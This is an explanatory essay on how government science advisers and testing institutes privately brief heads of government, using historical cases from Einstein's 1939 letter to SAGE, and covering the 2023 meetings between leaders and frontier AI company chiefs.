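# Government science advisers and private briefings on frontier AI risk

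## What science advisers do and what a private briefing contains

On 29 November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a four-page letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham asked the institute to publish it the next day, according to the Prime Minister's Office (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

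Heads of government receive most of their expert advice in private. Presidents, prime ministers and their cabinets are seldom scientists, so their decisions about vaccines, reactors or floods depend heavily on what a few people tell them. A private briefing is expert advice given to a decision-maker out of public view, in writing or in person, even if it is published later. Leaders rely on these briefings especially heavily for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the evidence about these models is held by the companies that build them, and it goes out of date within months.

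### The channels of advice

Britain's Government Chief Scientific Adviser advises the prime minister and cabinet on science and heads the Government Office for Science. The Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser* explains that no statute defines the post. John Beddington, who held it from 2008 to 2013, called the role "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion". No one person is an expert on viruses, reactors and machine learning, so much of the job is finding specialists in each subject and explaining what they know to ministers. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023* (2023), Stuart Wainwright, who ran the office during the pandemic, cites AI as one of the subjects on which it advises Downing Street, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) does comparable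 work for the US president.

Britain also has a more specialised post, the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. Jade Leung held it while serving as AISI's chief technology officer, and gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Combining such roles is efficient, but a prime minister who hears the same warning from a personal adviser and from a testing institute may mistake one opinion for two.

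Members of an outside council advise part-time while keeping their jobs in universities and companies. Britain has the Council for Science and Technology, which the Chief Scientific Adviser co-chairs, and the US president has the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST).

In a crisis, Britain convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) to advise COBR, the committee that directs the government's response and is named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. SAGE has no standing members and does not set policy, according to its *About us* page. Hallett (2025) counted 105 SAGE meetings between January 2020 and February 2022 and more than 350 contributing scientists in *Core decision-making and political governance*, the Covid-19 inquiry's report on how ministers made decisions.

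SAGE normally publishes its minutes once the emergency is over. Its publication scheme, *Coronavirus response* (2020), attributes the wait to security and the need for a safe space for frank advice. During Covid-19 the government published sooner, releasing the minutes of the first 34 meetings on 29 May 2020, according to the Government Office for Science's *Government publishes SAGE minutes*. National security can keep minutes secret for longer. The Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)* reports that they stayed classified after the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, and that the Chief Scientific Adviser had to rely on a smaller circle of experts with security clearance. SAGE's public list of its activations includes a volcanic eruption and a damaged reservoir but not Salisbury. The list also has no entry for AI or a cyberattack, but because it omits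 Salisbury, this is only weak evidence that SAGE has never been activated for either.

Unlike these bodies, a state testing institute produces its own evidence. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes its role as evaluating frontier models and "surfacing potential risks before they reach the public". The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2026 the British government announced that responsibility for AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) places a new AI Taskforce in the same office to spread AI through the public sector. The move thus brought AISI closer both to the prime minister and to the people responsible for promoting the technology it tests. By contrast, the science department, which included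 the Government Office for Science, became part of a merged ministry for business, innovation, science and trade that July. In the Royal Society's *Changes to government science department*, its president, Paul Nurse, responded that science must be "in no way a junior partner" there.

Intelligence analysts use both secret and open sources and write for readers with security clearance. They sometimes release intelligence publicly. According to the UK government, Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, posted Vladimir Putin's invasion plan on Twitter the week before Russian forces entered Ukraine.

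On 28 November 2026 Burnham also spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. The Prime Minister's Office said he asked them what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace of progress worried them, and what governments should do. It did not disclose their answers.

| Channel | Who pays the adviser | Where the evidence comes from | Who may see the advice | Normally published? |
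|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adviser | The state | Scientists inside and outside government | Prime minister, cabinet, senior officials | No, apart from formal reviews |
| Outside council | Mostly the members' own employers | Members' expertise and commissioned studies | The leader and senior officials | Often, as reports or letters |
| Emergency group (SAGE) | The state pays officials; most outside scientists work unpaid | Research from government, universities and industry | COBR, ministers, departments | Yes, usually after the emergency; not in security cases |
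| State testing institute | The state | Its own tests of AI models | Ministers, officials and, in part, the developers | Research often; briefings to ministers seldom |
| Intelligence assessment | The state | Secret and open sources | Readers with clearance | No, with rare exceptions |
| Company briefing | The company | Its own models and internal research | Whomever the company chooses to tell | No |

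Company briefings have the most recent evidence and the clearest conflict of interest, because the adviser's employer sells the product. State-funded advisers are not entirely free of this conflict, because a government testing institute must usually get access to unreleased models from their developers.

### From a test result to a decision

An invented case shows how advice is passed on. Testers at a state institute give a new model access to a replica of a company's computer network and tell it to break in. They switch off the developer's safety filters and run the test 20 times, and the model succeeds in 6 of them.

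The technical finding is a success rate of 30%, which should be read with caution. It comes from only 20 runs, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%, and no security staff were watching the replica. The finding also covers only the question that somebody thought to ask, and during Covid-19 the questions were often poor. Patrick Vallance, then Chief Scientific Adviser and since July 2026 chair of the AI Taskforce, told the inquiry that some requests were "too granular for the evidence that was available"; other scientists received vague requests. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who modelled the virus, said his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether ministers would accept anything so radical. An AI institute could make the same mistake without any pressure from above, by never running the test whose result would call for an unwelcome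 measure.

Someone then writes a summary saying that "the model can attack a company network without human help". This is true, but it leaves out the 14 failures, the missing filters and the absent defenders. A summary can also omit disagreement among the experts. SAGE's written output was a consensus statement, which civil servants turned into briefs for ministers. Angela McLean, who became Chief Scientific Adviser in 2023, told the inquiry that a consensus is "not the same as reaching a compromise view". Done properly, it gives the central scientific view and, where it matters, the spread of opinion around it, but a hurried summary leaves out that spread.

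British intelligence analysts have written rules for this step, which also describe well what a briefing should contain. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025; PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment), the analyst puts the key judgements first, separates judgements based on information from those based on assumption, and includes contradictory evidence where it matters. The analyst also tells readers whether the view has changed since the last assessment and where two departments or agencies cannot agree, and keeps a fully referenced version for audit. In the invented case, a reader who doubted the one-line summary could use that version to trace it back to the 20 runs.

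The summary goes to the minister's private office, the few civil servants who manage the minister's papers and diary. They may cut it to a paragraph, which loses detail, or hold it for a quieter day, which delays it. Hallett describes similar bottlenecks in the devolved governments. In Wales the public health agency reached ministers only through the Chief Medical Officer, and Mark Drakeford, then first minister, could not rule out that his government would have acted differently early in 2020 if it had heard from the agency more directly. The agency does not hold a full record of the advice it gave in those months, so some of that advice cannot be recovered. Hallett says decision-makers should go back to the official minutes and papers rather than rely on second-hand accounts.

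A minister may have a question that nobody in the room can answer. Only the testers know, for example, whether the attack would have worked on a hospital with a guarded network, and they are two or three steps away. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, had this complaint about SAGE in the first weeks of the pandemic, and it was one of her reasons for setting up a Scottish advisory group. Ministers' own technical knowledge also varies. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, reports seven months of research on intelligence that analysts had produced with AI tools. An account of the findings, *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, notes that technical knowledge of AI "varied greatly among decision-makers". The research concerned AI as an analyst's tool, not as a threat, but a minister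 who cannot judge AI-assisted intelligence will probably also struggle to judge the risks of AI.

The decision also depends on cost, law, allies and public opinion, which scientists do not supply. The minister might wait, warn hospitals and banks, or ask the developer to delay release. The reasoning is what most often goes missing at this point. In its March 2026 response to the inquiry, the UK government listed the failure "to turn scientific advice into coherent policy in a transparent, methodical way" among the failures of the pandemic. If officials record only the choice, nobody can tell afterwards whether the minister weighed the finding and rejected it or never understood it.

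### How official assessments state uncertainty

"Likely" may mean 55% to the person who writes it and 90% to the person who reads it, a problem that experiments on readers have confirmed. Defence Intelligence developed a common scale in the early 2000s, and an updated form now serves the whole British intelligence assessment community. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the current Probability Yardstick:

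| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts express probabilities in words because most of their judgements do not come from quantitative data, and "57%" would suggest a precision they do not have. There are gaps between the ranges for a similar reason, since few analysts can tell 21% from 24%. The guidance also discourages statements of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because "might" sounds like a judgement but does not commit the analyst to one.

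Science advisers and testing institutes do not belong to that community and often choose their own words. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes an example from the AISI letter, in a passage that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee. The institute prefaces its main warning with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", and then says what "could" happen. The institute is open about its doubt, but a reader cannot tell whether the directors had a probability of 20% or 70% in mind.

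A careful assessment reports both probability and analytical confidence. Analytical confidence describes how sound and stable the basis of a judgement is, and British analysts rate it as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and fast-moving the subject is.

The chance of drawing a heart from a full, shuffled pack is 25%, which is "unlikely" on the yardstick, and confidence is as high as it can be because everyone knows what is in the pack. Analysts might also judge it "unlikely" that a foreign state will steal a particular AI model this year, but on the word of a single informant. A second informant could move that estimate to "likely" overnight, while no further study will change the odds on the card. A minister who hears "unlikely, low confidence" therefore has a reason to pay for better information, or to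 prefer steps that are easy to reverse. The two scales do overlap in practice, since analysts with thin evidence should also avoid "remote chance" and "almost certain". But merging them would hide whether a middling probability reflects a well-understood risk or ignorance.

### Infrastructure dependence and systemic risk

Infrastructure dependence means that essential services rely on suppliers or technologies they cannot quickly replace. For example, a hospital might keep its patient records with one cloud company and need a year to move them. Systemic risk is the risk that one failure will affect many organisations that society relies on, either by spreading between them or by hitting them all at once. Dependence often creates systemic risk, but only when many organisations depend on the same supplier or technology.

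Suppose that two countries each have ten banks that use outside suppliers for their payment systems, and that any supplier has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. In one country, each bank has its own supplier, and the suppliers fail independently. In the other, all ten banks share one supplier.

| | Ten independent suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks hit in a year | 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 | 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 |
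| Chance that at least one bank is hit | 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten are hit together | 0.02¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10¹⁷ | 1 in 50 |

The average is the same in both countries, though trouble of some kind is nine times as common in the first. But customers can turn to the other nine banks if one bank's payments stop, and they have no alternative if all ten stop. An official who asked each bank about its own risk would hear "2%" everywhere in both countries, and would find the difference only by asking who supplies whom.

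The yardstick is too coarse to help here, because one in 50 and one in 10¹⁷ both count as a "remote chance", although the first is about two thousand trillion times as likely. Britain's National Risk Register uses much finer odds. Its threshold is a chance of at least one in 20,000 over five years, according to the Institute for Government. A briefing on systemic risk therefore needs a numerical probability, even a rough one, and an estimate of how many organisations would fail together.

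A shared supplier may still be the right choice, because a large specialist may be much better at security than ten small firms. If its yearly chance of failure were 0.5% instead of 2%, the expected number of banks hit would fall to 0.05 a year, though the chance of losing all ten would still be 1 in 200. An adviser can only explain the trade-off. It is a political judgement how many extra small failures a country should accept to avoid a rare collapse.

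The figure of one in 10¹⁷ also holds only if the suppliers fail independently, which real suppliers rarely do. Suppose that all ten run the same software, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that attackers find a flaw in it that disables them all. The chance of a total failure is then about 1 in 1,000, however many contracts the banks have signed. An AI model that is good at finding flaws in common software raises that chance for every bank at the same time. The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill reflects the same reasoning. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, the firms that run other organisations' computer systems.

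## How scientific advice reached leaders before 2023

### The letter to Roosevelt, 1939

Scientists privately briefed heads of government long before offices existed for the purpose. In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in the United States, feared that Germany would build a bomb from uranium. He had no official post and no way into the White House, so he drafted a letter for Albert Einstein, a more famous physicist, to sign. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) was careful to show how sure he was of each claim. He told the president that scientists would almost certainly achieve a nuclear chain reaction soon. He thought it "conceivable—though much less certain" that very powerful bombs would follow, and said that such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry.

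The letter took ten weeks to reach Roosevelt. According to an essay from the University of Washington's information school, the group first approached the aviator Charles Lindbergh, who never replied. They then turned to Alexander Sachs, an economist and unofficial adviser to Roosevelt. The president's staff thought Sachs talked too much and kept him at a distance, and the outbreak of war in September delayed him further. On 11 October Sachs read the letter aloud to Roosevelt, who said the point was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up".

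Eight days after Sachs's visit, Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had convened a board of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy (Roosevelt, 1939, *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*). The Carnegie Endowment (2005) puts the initial funding at $6,000. Progress was so slow that Einstein wrote again, and the full industrial effort began only on 6 December 1941, almost 26 months after the visit.

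The direct result of Einstein's letter to Roosevelt was a small committee, though the letter often gets the credit for the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt's decisions in late 1941 owed more to the MAUD Committee, a group of physicists in Britain who had estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium would make a bomb and that the first could be ready by the end of 1943. Their estimate was firmer than Einstein's, and Vannevar Bush, an engineer who by then ran the US government's wartime research, took it to the president without the go-between that Einstein had used.

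### Lindemann's bombing estimate, 1942

Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, always had access to Winston Churchill because they were close friends. He was already using the friendship against other advisers before Churchill became prime minister. Henry Tizard, the chemist who led the scientific work on Britain's air defences, complained to Lindemann that Churchill had attacked the Air Defence Research Committee in writing, based on Lindemann's private criticisms, without first asking for Tizard's views (*Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*).

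During the war Lindemann ran a small statistical section for Churchill. He sent its findings to the prime minister as personal minutes, often with a recommendation or a draft for Churchill to sign, according to the catalogue of Lindemann's papers from the Centre for Scientific Archives (2024). The arrangement was quick, but it gave other experts little chance to object before Churchill acted.

*'Area Bombing' gets scientific support* (Cherrett, 2022) describes a minute that Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, sent Churchill on 30 March 1942 in favour of "de-housing" German workers. German raids on Britain suggested that a ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. A new bomber would fly about 14 missions before it was lost, carrying three tons each time, or roughly 40 tons in total. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943, enough to drop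 400,000 tons. If only half of that hit the 58 largest German towns, which had 22 million inhabitants, it would make 20 to 40 million people homeless. Lindemann had little doubt that the bombing would break the spirit of the people.

Other people did look at these numbers. Baker (1942), an Air Ministry officer, compared them with a colleague's estimate in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, found only slight differences and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough. Sinclair (1942), the minister for the air force, called the calculations "simple, clear and convincing" in *Minute, Sir Archibald Sinclair to Winston Churchill, 6/4/42*, though he added conditions about bomber production. But Baker's comparison covered how many tons Britain would need to drop, not how many it could deliver in time, which was the weak point.

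Tizard (1942), in *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42*, attacked that weak point, arguing that the policy could not be decisive before mid-1943. Cherwell (1942) replied in *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard, 22/4/42*, where he discussed bomber production and new radar equipment and maintained that, even on Tizard's low figures, the effects would be catastrophic for Germany. This was weaker than the original claim, since damage can be catastrophic without being decisive.

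The public knew nothing of the paper until 1961, when the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow described it in *Science and Government*. By Snow's account, Tizard judged the estimate of destroyed houses to be five times too high, and Patrick Blackett, a physicist who led operational research for the navy, independently judged it six times too high. Blackett thought the main mistake was to assume that every bomber built in the period would also drop all its bombs in that period. Snow reported that the bombing survey after the war found the estimate ten times too high. The American survey estimated that 7.5 million Germans were made homeless over the whole war.

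Lindemann's claim about morale was even weaker. He cited signs of strain in Hull, but a team led by J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman had studied the raids on Hull and Birmingham and found no breakdown of morale in either city.

Snow admired Tizard, and his account makes Lindemann's minute seem more decisive than it was. The Air Ministry had ordered attacks on residential areas in February, six weeks before Lindemann wrote. The minute strengthened that policy while Blackett wanted some of the same aircraft to hunt submarines in the Atlantic. Churchill trusted Lindemann, who had given him a precise number, more than he trusted the people who raised the strongest objections three weeks later.

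### The President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957 to 1973

A committee is one way to avoid depending on a single adviser. According to doc.surf's *President's Science Advisory Committee*, President Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) on 21 November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellites, by moving an older defence committee into the White House. Several hundred scientists served on its panels. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel write in their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent* that the main function of PSAC, the president's science adviser and a staff of about a dozen scientists was to give independent advice that could counterbalance the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" of government agencies. The Pentagon, for instance, had an interest in its own weapons, and PSAC could tell the president whether they were likely to work.

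Some of these advisers publicly opposed President Nixon's programmes. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, recalls several examples in *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*. In March 1968, before Nixon took office, he and the physicist Hans Bethe published an article in *Scientific American* on the problems of missile defence, drawing on their work for PSAC panels. A year later Garwin prepared a report for Nixon that recommended withdrawing government support from the supersonic transport, a subsidised passenger aircraft. Nixon continued the programme and kept the report secret. Garwin later testified against the aircraft to Congress, which stopped the funding in 1971.

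Secrecy also allowed officials to misdescribe advice. The same book's chapter on missile defence, *Invoking the Experts*, opens with a dispute over Safeguard, a system Nixon had requested money for in early 1969. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, cited an expert committee's report as support for the equipment. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the committee, replied that it had never made the recommendations Foster attributed to it. People who could not read the report could not check which man was right. An adviser in Drell's position can either let the false account stand or contradict the people he advises.

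Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and the White House science office in early 1973. He passed some of their duties to Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. Stever's *In War and Peace* (2002) confirms that public opposition from past and present PSAC members was "an immediate reason", though it does not present this as the only one. Nixon's complaint about that opposition had some merit, because a president can hardly think aloud in front of advisers who may testify against his decision. He also wanted a smaller White House staff. But the foundation was outside the White House and depended on it for its budget, so it was in a weak position to challenge the Pentagon.

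### Permanent posts in London and Washington

In 1964 Harold Wilson's government made Zuckerman the first Chief Scientific Adviser to the whole British government. He had helped run both the Hull and Birmingham study and Britain's postwar bombing survey. The new standing post gave the prime minister an adviser whose position did not depend on personal friendship, although the adviser's influence still depended heavily on whether the prime minister wanted to listen.

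American scientists began pressing for a replacement for the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) within weeks after Gerald Ford became president in August 1974. In 1976 Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) by statute, which gives it a protection that the British post lacks. A president who dislikes the advice can ignore the office or leave its directorship vacant, as Donald Trump did for almost two years from 2017, but cannot abolish it without Congress.

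### SAGE in the pandemic

Neither post was designed to handle an emergency alone. Britain first used the name SAGE for its emergency group during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the group met from 22 January 2020, usually twice a week, according to the Government Office for Science. Patrick Vallance, the Chief Scientific Adviser, and Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer, co-chaired it. Specialist groups on modelling, behaviour and respiratory viruses prepared papers. Members discussed these at the main meeting and agreed a view, which the two chairs then explained to ministers in non-technical language.

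At first the government published neither SAGE's minutes nor the names of those who attended its meetings. In a letter of 4 April to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Vallance said that withholding the names protected members from lobbying and threats to their safety. Ministers were telling the public that they were "following the science", but nobody outside could check what the science was. Newspapers reported in April that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief aide, had attended meetings, raising the question of whether a political adviser had influenced the experts. In May David King, a former Chief Scientific Adviser, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE that met in public, and the Justice Initiative, a human-rights organisation, filed a freedom of information request (Justice Initiative, 2020).

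When the first minutes came out on 29 May, Reuters counted 51 documents, covering meetings up to 7 May. The government held back later minutes because they concerned "policy advice still under live consideration". Even so, Research Professional News reported that publishing minutes during an emergency was unprecedented (*Dominic Cummings a participant, tracing capacity for only five cases a week*).

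In February 2020, SAGE recorded that health officials could trace the contacts of only about five new cases a week. That figure was kept from the public until the end of May, more than two months after the government gave up community testing. Universities and local health teams might have offered staff and laboratories if they had known of the shortage in February, but by the end of May they could not have done much with the information.

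A government may be justified in withholding minutes for a time so that advisers can speak frankly. But a capacity figure is a fact about the country, not advice to a minister, and a government can publish such facts without revealing who argued for what.

### The AI reports of 2016 and 2021

Government science advisers took up AI in 2016, through published reports. That year a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, beat one of the world's best Go players. OSTP held five public workshops on AI and collected 161 written responses. On 12 October the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council coordinates science policy across federal agencies, and its AI subcommittee included the Treasury, the CIA and the National Security Agency.

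The council discussed general AI, which it defined as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It also described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems until machines far exceed human intelligence. It expected general AI to take "at least decades". In the covering letter, John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called human-level general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. Yet the council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave it at least an even chance by 2040, and the four-year difference is too small to reconcile the two views. The council had grounds for distrusting such forecasts, since a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 had found that most of them put general AI 20 years away. But a poor forecasting record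 is a reason to give a wide range of dates rather than a confident "very unlikely".

The council also argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. It expected work on existing security and safety problems to build the skills needed for larger ones later. The argument was sensible in 2016, when the useful measures were mostly research and training. It is weaker for expensive precautions that make sense only if the danger is real, such as delaying the release of a powerful model.

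The council's recommendations, issued three months before the Obama administration left office, included three about warning. It wanted the AI subcommittee to report regularly to senior officials on milestones, the government to watch progress abroad, and companies to tell the government when milestones were likely to arrive soon. Researchers had suggested as possible signs a robot that could do all of a household's cleaning, a single method that worked across many applications, and systems that could transfer what they learned from one task to another. Large language models later provided striking examples of the last two, but progress on the robot was slower. The council also foresaw that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor. It did not recommend any legal duty to disclose, so the plan relied on companies to volunteer information.

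Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google, spoke at the council's workshop on safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper with Amodei as lead author, describes how machines can pursue their instructions in harmful ways. Burnham consulted Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, ten years later.

Four weeks after the American report, Britain published the Government Office for Science's *Artificial intelligence*, which gave the views of Mark Walport, then Chief Scientific Adviser. The report began as a seminar on the legal and ethical questions that AI raised, which Walport chaired with Mark Sedwill, the senior official at the Home Office. It looked only three to five years ahead and covered privacy, biased data, accountability and jobs. Walport gave ministers conflicting estimates of the effect on jobs. One study found that automation would affect 35% of British jobs over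 10 to 20 years, and another put only 10% at risk. He also saw a difficulty with keeping a "human in the loop", because an official who never questions the machine provides no oversight, while one who overrules it will look reckless if the decision turns out badly.

Walport did not discuss general AI or the possibility that people might lose control of advanced systems, largely because his work came from a seminar on how government may lawfully use data. Ministers could still have mistaken it for a complete survey of the risks. He listed possible safeguards, such as an ombudsman and certification for people who write algorithms, but noted that none was government policy. In 2018 the government set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise on much the same questions.

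By 2021 the main concern in Washington was China, whose leaders had held their own study session on AI in 2018. Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and appointed 12 of its 15 members, and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the rest, according to HSToday. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and other members worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. They understood the technology, but their companies also stood to gain from some of the public spending they proposed. The commissioners unanimously approved their final report and submitted it to Congress and the president on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

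The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in the executive summary of its *Final Report* that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It urged the armed forces to be ready to use AI by 2025 and asked for $32 billion a year in civilian research funding by 2026. The commissioners also warned that the United States was "almost entirely reliant on foreign sources" for the most advanced chips. In their January 2021 draft, they forecast that 90% of high-volume production of leading-edge chips would soon be in Taiwan, China and South Korea. They wanted several sources of such chips inside the United States.

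The government then did much of what the commission had advised. In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the domestic chip industry, and the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Other officials and the industry had been asking for similar measures, so these steps cannot be credited to the commission alone.

The commissioners paid less attention to dependence on American companies. In the draft, they expected a few firms to become entrenched as the dominant digital platforms, but saw this as a danger mainly if the firms were Chinese. The executive summary contains no warning about hospitals and banks all relying on one American AI model.

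It does not mention general AI either, although the Future of Life Institute (2020) and two other groups concerned with catastrophic risks had raised them with the commission in joint comments. The January draft called breakthroughs towards general AI "decades away and in no way guaranteed", and encouraged the United States to pursue them. The commissioners were more cautious about forecasting in *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the final report. They wrote that five years earlier few people would have predicted systems that could write almost like a human. OpenAI released ChatGPT 21 months after the commission submitted the report.

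## 2023: the first briefings of heads of government on frontier AI

ChatGPT had about 100 million users two months after its release in November 2022. By spring 2023, presidents and prime ministers wanted to know what such systems could do, and few officials could tell them. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who joined the British science department that June, found one frontier AI researcher among its roughly 1,500 civil servants, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023). So leaders turned to AI companies, which employed many of the people who understood the technology.

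### The White House, 4 May

Kamala Harris, then vice-president, hosted four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The White House readout (2023) lists nine other officials, including Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. President Biden came in briefly. MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs Scolds on AI Responsibility* quotes him as telling the executives, "I hope you can educate us."

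Prabhakar's invitation, which Axios obtained for *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023), proposed discussing "the risks we each see in current and near-term AI development". According to the readout, the group talked about how open companies should be about their systems, how to test them, and how to protect them from attackers. The CEOs' only listed commitment was to keep talking to the administration. The readout does not record what any of them said, so outsiders cannot compare the risks they described that day with what their models later did.

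An unnamed official explained Meta's absence by telling CNN that the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space" (Fortune, 2023). Meta was the largest company releasing models that anyone could download and modify, so the main advocate of open models took no part in a discussion of how to keep models secure.

Biden had also discussed AI with PCAST, his council of outside experts, earlier in the spring. In May the council set up a working group on generative AI. The physicist Laura Greene and the mathematician Terence Tao led its nine members, four of whom worked for Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Google. The group's work was much more open than the meeting of 4 May. It held a public session on 19 May, with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the announced speakers, according to Pandaily's *Terence Tao Leads White House’s Generative AI Working Group*. It also invited anyone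 to submit up to five pages of ideas.

All five questions in the White House's *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input* (2023) concern disinformation, impersonation or the drowning out of real voices in politics. None covers loss of control or essential services that rely on AI. The working group said it might seek more input later.

### Downing Street, 24 May

Less than three weeks later, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and Chloe Smith, the science secretary, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The public record is the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement from Sunak and the company heads, so the people who gave the briefing also helped write the account of it. It names no other officials, so it is unclear whether a science adviser was there to question what the company heads said.

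According to the statement, the group discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", meaning threats to humanity's survival. It does not identify who raised them or describe any evidence offered. Six days later Altman, Hassabis and Amodei made their general opinion public by signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Whether they showed Sunak any test results or only told him what they feared has not been made public.

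The chiefs also agreed to work with a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic later promised the taskforce's researchers access to their models.

### San Francisco, 20 June

Biden next heard from a group that included some of the industry's best-known critics. Gangitano (2023), in *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023*, names eight outside guests at the Fairmont Hotel:

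- Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology
- Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group
- Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI
- Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford
- Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford
- Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI
- Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel laureate in chemistry
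- Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy

Reporters were in the room for about five minutes and heard Biden say that he had "a lot to learn" (Biden, 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*). The reporters left at 1:17 pm and his motorcade left the hotel at 2:50 pm, so the private part of the meeting lasted at most 93 minutes.

Tristan Harris described the discussion with President Biden on the radio two days later, in KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023). The guests talked about discrimination, predictive policing, facial recognition errors, and public funding for research on medicine and climate. Harris spoke about truth and democracy. He told the interviewer about a fake video of Biden announcing a military draft and a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon.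 In a talk that March, he had cited a figure on how many AI researchers feared extinction, but by his account he raised a different subject with the president.

Harris also said that the group did not discuss specific regulations at the meeting with the president. He discussed those with OSTP and other officials, and one example he gave was making companies legally liable for the harm their models cause. The White House said that top officials were by then meeting two or three times a week on AI (Fortune, 2023).

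The day before he met the critics, Biden attended a fundraiser on the same trip co-hosted by Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI and a member of Microsoft's board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023).

### The Frontier AI Taskforce

Sunak's taskforce was meant to give the government its own evidence. Hogarth, its chair, wrote that without a neutral tester there was a risk of "AI companies marking their own homework". It became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had recently run the domestic policy side of Sunak's private office, so he knew the people who decided what the prime minister read.

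The advisory board had seven initial members:

| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | AI researcher and Turing Award winner |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher, formerly at OpenAI |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
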